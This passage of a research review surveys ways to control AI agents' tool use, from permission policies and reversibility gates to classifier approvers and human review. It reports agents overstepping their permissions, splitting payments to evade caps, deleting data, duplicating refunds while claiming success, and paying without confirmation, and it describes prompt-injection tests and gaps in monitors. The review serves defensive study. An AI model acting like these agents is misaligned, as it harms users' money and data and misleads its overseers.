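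Their guiding principle is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The shop's agent needs to look up orders and issue refunds, but not to delete customer records. If it can't delete them, the shop doesn't need to know how often the agent would try.

Models don't reliably follow this principle on their own. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools that could all do the job. Three were ordinary and three were needlessly powerful, such as a tool that writes directly to the staff database instead of going through the usual form. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones in 64.9% of tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in under 10%, mostly after errors. It used a powerful tool as its first choice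 in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Further training substantially lowered the rates, but it doesn't block a model from using a powerful tool.

### From withholding a tool to undoing a call

The strictest design is to leave a tool off the harness's list. The harness runs only the functions on that list, so if the model invents a call to `delete_customer`, the call doesn't run. But the agent then can't help a customer who wants the shop to delete her record.

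Read-only credentials are a slightly looser restriction. A credential is a password or token that a service checks before acting on a request, and a database rejects any change requested with a read-only one. This works even if the harness has a bug, but it fails if the agent finds a stronger credential, as the PocketOS agent did.

A sandbox lets the agent make changes only within a restricted area. An agent working on a copy of a project can delete every file in the copy without affecting the original. Sandboxes suit coding better than customer service, because a refund or an email is useful only if it takes effect outside the sandbox.

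Allow rules let a tool call run, ask rules hold it for approval, and deny rules block it. A developer might let a coding agent read any file, make it ask before installing software, and forbid it to touch the live database. Users can loosen these rules by changing the settings. Some systems have a second model decide the doubtful cases.

Limits on a tool's arguments can cap the size of an action. If the shop caps refunds at $50 each and $1,000 a day, even a broken agent can't refund more than $1,000 a day. The daily cap matters because an agent can get around a cap on single transfers by splitting a payment, as Llama did in Yu and colleagues' simulated bank.

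The loosest design lets the call go ahead but delays it or keeps it reversible, as Railway now does with deletions.

### One refund under a written policy

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. A rule can also say what happens to a blocked call: the software can stop the agent, consult the user or return an error message. In a simplified version of this language, the shop's policy might be:

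```
allow   get_order      if the order belongs to this customer
allow   issue_refund   if the order belongs to this customer
forbid  issue_refund   if the amount is over $50; ask a member of staff
```

The harness identifies "this customer" from her login, so the model can't change which customer that is. When she asks for a refund on the cracked kettle, the model first calls `get_order` for order 4417, which the policy allows. It then calls `issue_refund` for $30. The checker applies the forbid rule first, which doesn't block the refund because $30 is below the limit. It then applies the allow rules, which permit the refund because the order is hers.

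If the model had written $300 by mistake, the call would have gone to a staff member. If it had written order number 4471, which belongs to someone else, Progent would have blocked the call, because it blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, Progent also returns the reason for the block to the model, so the agent can correct the number and try again. The check doesn't use a model, so the same call always gets the same result under the same policy.

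A shop can write three rules by hand, but a personal assistant needs different permissions for every request. Progent therefore has a language model draft a policy from the user's request and revise it as the agent learns more. Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that a colleague has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent then finds that the list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading emails and posting messages.

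Progent applies a new policy automatically if it allows only calls that the current policy already allows. Any other change needs approval. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, compares the two policies, so the model that drafts the new one can't widen the agent's permissions without approval. In one set of tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks whose data contain hidden instructions meant to mislead the agent. The agent carried out the planted action in 39.9% of cases without Progent. With Progent and automatic approval of every request for wider permissions, the rate fell to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. When a person reviewed the policies, the rate fell to zero. A cruder defense that removed whole tools at the start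 stopped fewer planted actions and left more ordinary tasks unfinished.

These were deliberate attacks, so the results apply only partly to honest mistakes. The checker doesn't use the reason for a call, so it would stop a stray payment as readily as a planted one. But honest mistakes tend to stay close to the task. On a second benchmark, most of the planted actions that got through used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Refunding a customer who wanted a replacement kettle is a similar case, and a model-written policy could easily allow it. Writing the policy by hand may not prevent such mistakes, because *Progent*'s guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make errors when they write them.

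### Blocking what the agent cannot undo

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, base the decision on whether the call can be undone. For each tool that changes something, a person lists the tools that could undo it and gives each a weight *w*, up to 1, for their confidence in it. An exact undo scores *w*. An undo that works only under some condition, such as a time limit, scores *w* when the condition holds and zero otherwise. One that leaves a loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores *w*(1 − *ℓ*), where *ℓ* is the size of the loss from 0 to 1. Irreversible actions score zero, as do those with effects outside the system.

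A sequence of steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks any call that scores below 0.80. If *w* is 0.95, for example, a loss of 0.1 gives a score of 0.855 and the call runs, while a loss of 0.2 gives 0.76 and the call is blocked.

Kang and colleagues tried this on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Each figure in the table is the average task reward from 150 attempted runs.

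| Model | Airline, no gate | Airline, POLAR | Shop, no gate | Shop, POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | 0.473 | 0.047 | 0.076 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 | 0.387 | 0.168 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 | 0.462 | 0.213 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 | 0.478 | 0.101 | 0.076 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.527 | 0.453 | 0.455 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 | 0.541 | 0.383 | 0.173 |

POLAR helped the four weaker models with the airline tasks and hurt the two stronger ones. In the shop tasks, it more than halved the reward of both stronger models. It blocked GPT-OSS 120B's attempts to return delivered items 150 times and its attempts to exchange them 103 times, although these are ordinary requests in a shop. Across all three settings, the reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting.

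The airline gains may not come from the reversibility scores at all. Kang and colleagues also tested a version that had no usable undo actions and therefore blocked nearly every change. It raised Qwen3-8B's airline reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. A weak agent may do better simply because it changes less. The researchers didn't record which blocked calls would have done harm, so their results provide very little evidence of the gate's benefit, though they do show a good deal about its drawbacks.

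### Labels that describe what a tool does

POLAR needs someone to describe every tool by hand. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, lets developers include a description with the tool itself. They can label a tool read-only, destructive or idempotent (repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect). A harness might run read-only tools immediately, ask before running destructive ones and safely retry idempotent ones. If a tool has no labels, the harness should assume that it is destructive and unsafe to repeat.

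These labels are only advice. The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) says they "aren't enforcement", because nothing stops a tool labeled read-only from deleting files. It tells harness developers to rely on labels only from sources they trust, and to use sandboxes or network controls if they need a guarantee.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no labels on 58.8% of 2,766 tools, and every developer in the sample had labeled either all of their tools or none. The cautious defaults should cover unlabeled tools, but harnesses differ in how strictly they apply them. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) estimates that roughly nine in ten destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server that runs them.

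In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose compulsory labels that record what a tool can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. Separate software would enforce rules based on these labels. In their example, a calendar agent unintentionally discloses private information. A user's appointment for a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to a colleague.

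A rule that checks only the tool's name would allow this, since the agent is supposed to send such emails. With labels, the software can block any email containing data marked as private from the recipient. Doshi and colleagues also include rules that require a call. For instance, after changing an event, the agent must email every attendee once. Most permission systems can stop an agent from making a call it shouldn't make, but can't stop it from omitting a required one. Other rules allow safe calls without asking the user, or have the software ask the user about unclear cases.

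The researchers checked the design by describing it in Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied. The agent could still create an event, move it and notify people under the rules, which shows that they are consistent and allow useful work. But the researchers checked a formal model, not a running agent, so they did not measure the effect on harm or task completion. The guarantee also fails if someone labels the appointment public.

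### Keys that make a repeated request harmless

The idempotent label deals with an error that even a careful agent can make. Suppose the shop's agent issues the $30 refund and the connection times out. The refund may or may not have gone through. If the agent tries again, the customer may receive $60 instead of $30.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied such duplicates in 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models. When the action had gone through and only the confirmation was missing, the six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated it 0.5% of the time, because they checked before retrying. When the original request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes.

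An agent can't fully solve this problem by being more careful, because a delayed request looks exactly like a lost one when the agent checks. An agent that always completes the task after a lost request must retry at some point, and if the original was only delayed and arrives after the retry, both go through. Waiting works if the longest possible delay is short and known. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still led to duplicates in 16% of episodes.

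An idempotency key lets an agent retry a request safely without knowing whether the first attempt succeeded. The key is a code sent with the request, and the service acts on each code at most once, so a retry with the same key can't issue a second refund. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the action, its arguments and a rounded time. The rounding interval needs to be chosen with care, because a retry in the next interval would get a new key, and two identical purchases that the user wanted might share one.

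When Li let every action that changes something accept a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The models attached keys in 98% of episodes without further prompting. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the retry. When software attached the keys as well, agents did everything exactly once in 99% of episodes.

This is the best evidence for moving protection outside the model, because it involves current models, a measured harm and no apparent loss of completed work. But the type of software matters, since a harness that automatically retried failed requests lowered the share of episodes without duplicates or omissions from 72% to 50%. Users can't count on the agent to tell them about a duplicate, because agents reported success in 90% of episodes that had one.

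### What a rule cannot check

A key prevents a second refund, but not a first one that the customer didn't want. If she only asks whether the kettle qualifies for a refund and the agent issues one anyway, the shop's policy allows the call because the order is hers and $30 is under the limit. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that no rule can solve this problem. Software can establish whether a payment was within budget, but it can only estimate what the user wanted, and her intention can't be observed directly even afterwards. They propose that systems report the two results separately and require more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse, much as the action threshold does.

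Under broad rules, an agent allowed to delete files in a project can still delete the wrong ones. It can also choose a needlessly powerful tool among those it is allowed to use. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated Yang and colleagues' tasks with a note on each tool stating how much power it had. In the most successful case, the notes and an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Parkinson and colleagues see this as an addition to enforcement, and it could hardly replace enforcement when nearly half the tasks still fell short.

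Strict rules can do harm by stopping a task halfway. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, an agent pays a deposit to reserve an apartment, and the letting agency's own agent then demands the user's complete bank history. The security software correctly ends the process, and the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated or decided to hand over the documents. Bhatia and Neuman suggest attaching an undo action to the permission, so that permission to pay would come with a way to get the money back. Such a refund would require the agency's cooperation.

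Supporters of external permissions reply that many rules are too broad or too strict because they stay the same throughout a task. A coding agent needs to edit files at first, run tests later and publish its work only at the end. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose permissions that change with each phase of the task but stay within a limit the user sets at the start. When the system proposes permissions for the next phase, the agent receives only those within that limit. The system can always remove permissions, but it needs evidence, such as a passed test, to add them. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a permission that could work here because it specifies one tool, its allowed arguments and an expiry time.

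Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed the user's ceiling if certain conditions hold, but two of the earlier incidents show how those conditions can fail. One condition is that every action passes through the software that checks permissions, and a stray token gave the PocketOS agent a way around its intended limits. Another is that a call does no more than the software expects, and GPT-5.6 broke that condition when it deleted users' main folders. A narrower token would have contained the PocketOS error and a sandbox would have contained GPT-5.6's, so several layers of protection are safer than one well-written policy.

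Phases could also prevent the refund that the customer only asked about, by keeping the refund tool locked until she has agreed to receive $30 for order 4417. But if the agent decides from its own reading of the conversation that she has agreed, the permission again depends on the model's judgment. Zhang and Zhang accept that an agent's own evidence may unlock permissions below the ceiling, but conclude that a tighter guarantee needs something the agent can't produce itself, such as a person's fresh approval.

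## The view that a person or a second model must approve each consequential action

A permission rule can't distinguish a customer's request for a refund from her question about whether her kettle qualifies for one. Only a reviewer that reads the customer's message alongside the proposed tool call can do that. Some developers and regulators therefore want a reviewer to approve every consequential action before it happens. Some of them want the reviewer to be a person, while others prefer a second model because they think people soon approve whatever appears on the screen.

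### Why a person should decide

One argument for having a person give the approval is that someone who will be blamed for any harm has a reason to check carefully. A doctor who signs a prescription, for example, is normally held responsible for any harm it does. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says it is unclear whether a company whose AI prescribes would be held responsible in the same way, because the courts have hardly faced the question.

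A person may also know things that no model has access to. The customer who bought two pairs of headphones knows which pair she meant, but a second model receives only the same words as the first.

Finally, people may pay attention if the decisions are few and each one matters. Utah is testing how long a medical AI needs a physician to approve each decision. In October 2026, the state let an AI from Nolla Health write first-time acne prescriptions, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient gets it. For the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample every week. The AI can choose only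 from preapproved skin treatments, and it does not handle severe acne.

Accounts of the pilot differ. The company, quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), says two physicians approve each early prescription, and the last stage samples 10% of prescriptions each month. The pilot advances to the next stage only if the AI agrees with physicians 95% of the time, it causes no serious adverse events, and the state consents in writing.

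Only the first stage is a gate, because in the later stages the patient may already be using the cream when a physician finds a mistake. That seems reasonable for acne cream, which rarely does lasting harm, but it would be a poor model for payments. The number of patients is also small. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such case among 500.

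The 95% target is hard to interpret because physicians disagree with one another. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended over the first five months. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. Counting approval by either physician raised the rate to 97%, so the second physicians accepted about two-thirds of the renewals that the first had not. They saw only those cases, so their review could only raise the rate.

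The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend that pilot, arguing that patients who keep renewing a medicine without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A physician who examines the patient might notice this, even if every answer on the renewal form is correct. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. But a practitioner still had to authorize every request at that point, so the safety record reflects the practitioners' work as well as the AI's.

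### When people approve every step

Programmers who use coding agents can face dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day. Critics of human review expect approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many requests stop examining new ones.

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that many users are clicking by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence for this, because most of the commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 did more than the user wanted, a user who read every prompt carefully would still approve 99.9% of them.

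In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was similar among developers who carefully review the agent's code (61%) and those who don't (67%). Approving without close review was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents than among those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents. It was also more common among developers whose systems could injure someone if they failed. The sample wasn't random, and people may misremember their habits, but these answers show little sign that knowing the danger makes people review actions more closely.

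Many users also approve actions in advance by loosening their settings. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every command for a programming language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff let the company's coding agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python".

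*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains.

A fair test of human approval must also include these users. A developer who has allowed every Python command still appears to be approving the agent's actions, although most of the dangerous calls now run without her review.

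### How auto mode judges a call

Auto mode is a Claude Code setting in which a second model takes over most approvals. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides tool calls into three tiers:

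1. Calls that only read or search run immediately, as do calls that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let any code run.
2. Changes to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them in version control, which keeps earlier versions.
3. Everything else goes to the second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. This tier includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

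The classifier works in two stages. First, instructed to lean towards blocking, it answers yes or no in a single token. If it finds no problem, the call runs. If it flags the call, it rereads the same material and reasons in writing before it decides. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower check adds little overhead.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. When Anthropic tried including both the prose and the tool results, the classifier did worse at catching actions that went too far.

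This has a drawback, which Anthropic partly acknowledges. If the shop used such a classifier, the classifier's input would include the refund on order 4417 but nothing to show whether the agent had found that number in the database or made it up. The input would also leave out the fact that the customer had bought two pairs of headphones, and it would include her reply of "yes, please" without the offer she was accepting.

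Its consent rules treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) doesn't authorize deleting them in bulk, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than permission to fix it.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system brings in the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

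### Eight overeager calls and forty harmless ones

Anthropic ran the whole auto mode system on 10,000 ordinary tool calls made for its own employees, and the system blocked 0.4% of them. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real cases of what the company calls overeager behavior, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user would have approved. Auto mode allowed about nine of these (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

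Suppose 10 of every 10,000 calls are overeager. The next table applies Anthropic's error rates to that invented mix, first for the quick filter alone and then for both stages.

| Design | Overeager calls stopped, out of 10 | Harmless calls blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 9.3 | 849 | 1% |
| Quick filter, then reasoned check | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |

With both stages, auto mode stops about eight of the 10 overeager calls along with about 40 harmless ones. Five in six blocks are mistakes, but they do little harm if the agent only has to try another way.

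The reasoned check keeps about 809 harmless calls from being blocked but lets through one more overeager call. Dropping it would be worthwhile only if an average overeager call did nearly 800 times as much harm as a needless block. If a needless block costs ten cents, that threshold is about $78. The unwanted deletion of an old branch probably costs less than that, and the loss of a live database costs far more. It might therefore make sense to skip the reasoned check for the few tools that can do the most damage, and to accept more needless blocks there.

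In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated the user's approval of something related as approval of the action itself. In one case, the user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change), and the agent attempted a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. The user had never mentioned force-pushing. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

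This is a problem for the second camp, whose reason for having a judge was to work out what the user had agreed to.

### The classifier against 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison of the classifier with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the number of disagreements between the testers and the classifier, which are enough to fill in the whole table.

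| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. If both had to approve each command, they would have stopped 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the classifier.

Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They refused about 17% then and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

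The setting probably made people look worse than they are. The testers were working in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't harm them. The project wasn't theirs, so they also lacked the person's main advantage. And the commands were clearly dangerous, which favors a classifier that detects danger well but judges consent poorly. The comparison included only dangerous commands, so a judge that refused everything would have scored 100%.

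In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. No outside team appears to have repeated the experiment.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model rated how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

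Users chose their own mode, though, and some switch to manual approval for work that can go badly wrong. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks every call himself when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if people and the classifier judged equally well. The comparison also leaves out every session the safety system didn't flag.

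Anthropic tested its own product, and the results supported a decision to change the default. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The tester study is good evidence that people working through a stream of prompts miss obvious dangers, but much weaker evidence that an engineer would miss them when she knows she is about to change her company's database.

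### Independent tests of the second model

Outside researchers have found much higher error rates on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that had a clear purpose but did not specify exactly what or how much the agent should change. The agent made 253 changes in response. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the changes that went beyond what the user had authorized.

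Part of the problem was that 93 of the changes never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files inside the project. When the usual command for a cleanup wasn't available, the agent often edited the files that recorded the system's state, with much the same effect. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorized changes that did reach it, and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones. Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous requests on purpose, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They also tested a version from the spring, which Anthropic has since changed. Still, only the user knows what a vague request meant, and a second model can't find that out by reading the request more carefully.

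*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a different weakness, which people also share. A judge that reads only the command may be unable to tell what it will do. For example, `make clean` runs a list of instructions stored in the project, which might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

The Caper system first runs each command in a sandboxed copy with no network access. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted, then gives a short report to a model that decides whether the effects fit the request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

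The study used 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool also destroyed a protected file, and 102 matching tasks with the same request and command but a harmless tool. It then tested the same approver model with different evidence.

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm (%) | Safe twins blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6 | 61.8 |
| The same, with effects that a model predicted | 3.9 | 61.8 |
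| The same, with effects that Caper observed | 7.8 | 1.0 |

Without the observed effects, the approver prevented much of the harm only by blocking most of the harmless commands too. Inside Claude Code, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode's own classifier, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced it. The researchers ran both on a small OpenAI model, so the 62.7% isn't a fair measure of auto mode as Anthropic sells it. The twins are also close to the worst case for a judge that reads text, because they differ only in code it may never see. On 682 more varied tasks from another benchmark, the gap was smaller, at 14.8% against 10.0%.

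Anthropic has moved partly in this direction. The classifier now receives the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work.

A trial run helps with files and local databases, because the software can discard the result. It can't show what happens when an email reaches a customer or a payment reaches a bank. In those cases, Caper can only report that the command tried to make a connection, and its judge then has to settle the same question about consent as any other judge.

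### Fewer and larger decisions

People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them to approve a plan than when it asks permission for a single action. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some of those rejected plans must have been safe ones that users turned down because they preferred another approach, but users can hardly make that judgment without reading the plan.

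*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists plan approval as one way to interrupt users less often and names the coding agent Devin as an example. But a plan covers only what the agent expects to do. The PocketOS agent decided on its deletion only after it hit a problem, so its user could have approved a sensible plan and still lost the database. Plan approval also needs a rule that the agent must stop and ask before it does anything consequential that the plan didn't mention.

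In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked were more likely than the others to want it to check in when it left the original plan (59% against 34%).

OpenAI uses a sandbox to reduce the number of actions that need approval. Codex works freely inside the sandbox and needs approval only to act outside it. With Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a second model answers those approval requests instead of the user. The sandbox stays the same, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the setting as a change of reviewer that grants no new permissions.

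In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. A person spending ten seconds on each of the 720 requests would have needed two hours to find those seven.

The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a test that OpenAI built from synthetic cases. Auto mode's 83% isn't directly comparable, because Anthropic measured it on real cases. OpenAI also reports that its reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. The reviewer therefore rarely blocks requests that users would approve, but this doesn't show that the approvals were right, because some of those users may not have been looking.

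Several engineers let an agent work on its own except for certain actions. The engineer at Gusto takes over when the work involves live infrastructure. Kai Zhou, at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads each code review himself before the agent sends it to a colleague. Evan Magnussen, at Garner Health, told auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These engineers appear in Anthropic's publicity, so they aren't a random sample, but their exceptions resemble the actions with the highest thresholds in the earlier table.

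A classifier could also choose which calls the person reviews. At the error rates above, a user who reviews every call would see one overeager call in 1,000. If she reviewed only the calls that auto mode blocks, she would see about 48 of every 10,000, and eight of those 48 would be overeager. One in six might be often enough to keep her attention. But she would never see the two overeager calls that the classifier missed, and most misses are mistakes about consent, which she is best placed to catch. So a sound design would probably also send her every payment, outgoing message and change to live systems, whether or not the classifier blocks it.

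### A trial that could decide between them

None of these studies randomly assigns actions in people's own work to different judges and compares the results. A better trial would recruit developers and randomly assign each of their sessions to one of three conditions. The developer would approve every consequential action, approve only those that a second model flags, or leave all the decisions to that model. A day later, the developer would look at what each action had changed and say whether they had wanted it. Since developers might defend their own approvals, someone else who had read the whole session should rate the actions too.

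The trial should also measure how often each judge blocked an action that the user wanted, and how much of her time the approvals took. Distinguishing a miss rate of 17% from one of 30% would take roughly 160 overeager actions for each judge. If one call in 1,000 is overeager, each judge would need about 160,000 calls, which a large company could collect fairly easily. Payments and deletions of live data are rarer, so the researchers would have to plant them in a copy of the developer's system, where they could do no harm.

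The results should be reported separately for each kind of action. For deletions, the person and the second model should both see the observed effects, and the second model may well judge better. For payments and messages, the right decision depends more on what the user meant, so a person might do better even if she misses most dangerous shell commands. But if people who saw only three or four payment requests a day still approved most of the wrong ones, the main remaining argument for a human approver would be that someone has to be accountable for the result.

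## Whether restraint learned on some tools carries over to others

Developers keep giving agents new tools, so deployed agents often have tools they weren't trained on. If a model that has learned to ask before deleting a calendar event also asks before cancelling an order, developers can teach it restraint once. Otherwise, every new tool needs its own training examples or its own check outside the model. People who want to solve the problem through training assume that restraint will carry over, while people who want outside checks assume that it won't.

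### An office for training and a shop for testing

The most direct test comes from EffectWorld, a simulated world that Kovalenko and Redchych released in October 2026. Its tools fall into the four types described at the start, and each type has its own rule.

| Effect | Office tools | Shop tools | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Work out the date of "next Friday" | Estimate a delivery | Skip it if the value is already known |
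| Read | Find events, list emails | Search products, look up an order | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Create or move an event | Add to the cart, change a delivery address | Read the current state first |
| Destructive | Delete an event, send an email | Place, cancel or refund an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Each tool's definition also specifies which records the tool reads and changes, and whether repeating a call has a further effect. With this information, a program can judge an agent without a person or a second model. The program replays the agent's calls on a fresh copy of the world and checks that the user confirmed every destructive call, that the agent never repeated a write that should happen only once, and that it read each record before changing it. A task counts as solved only if the agent passes these checks, reaches the goal,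 reports the right facts and changes nothing else.

By default, the model sees none of these declarations, only the usual tool descriptions and a system prompt that gives the rules in words.

Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 3,000 tasks for an office assistant with 18 tools, mixed with about 15,000 public examples of tool use. In the example solutions to the office tasks, the assistant always asked before it deleted or sent anything. They then tested the model in an online shop whose 17 tools shared no names, arguments or record types with the office tools. The system prompt's rules applied equally well in the shop, so a model that had learned them as rules about the effects of actions should have followed them there.

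### Careful with email, careless with money

On new office tasks of the kinds it had practiced, the model's success rate rose from 53% to 99%. Before training, it made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks, partly because it rarely asked before sending an email. After training, it made almost none.

In the shop, success rose from 74% to 83%, and the model used about a third as much text per task. But unconfirmed destructive calls, which in the shop meant paying, cancelling or refunding without the user's agreement, rose from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks. Most tasks didn't call for any of these actions, so the overall count understates how common the problem was in the tasks that did. On 28 tasks that asked for a purchase, the trained versions paid without asking in 13 to 19. In one case, the model confirmed a purchase properly, then placed the same order twice more because the user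 disliked the wording of its answer.

Before training, then, Qwen3-4B was fairly careful with money and careless with email. Training made it careful with email and less careful with money.

Three other small models showed the same pattern. After training, their unconfirmed calls in the shop rose from 1 to 45 (Qwen3-1.7B), from 2 to 6 (Phi-4-mini) and from 2 to 39 (Falcon3-3B). These increases exaggerate how much restraint the models lost, because the untrained versions solved at most 14% of the shop tasks and probably had few chances to pay for anything. Qwen3-4B is a fairer test because it could solve three-quarters of the tasks before training.

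Even in the office, the model learned to ask for confirmation before sending something but not to ask who should receive it. Some test requests gave a first name that two contacts shared. No version of Qwen3-4B ever asked which person the user meant, and one trained version invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 meetings.

### Why the model called the nearest tool

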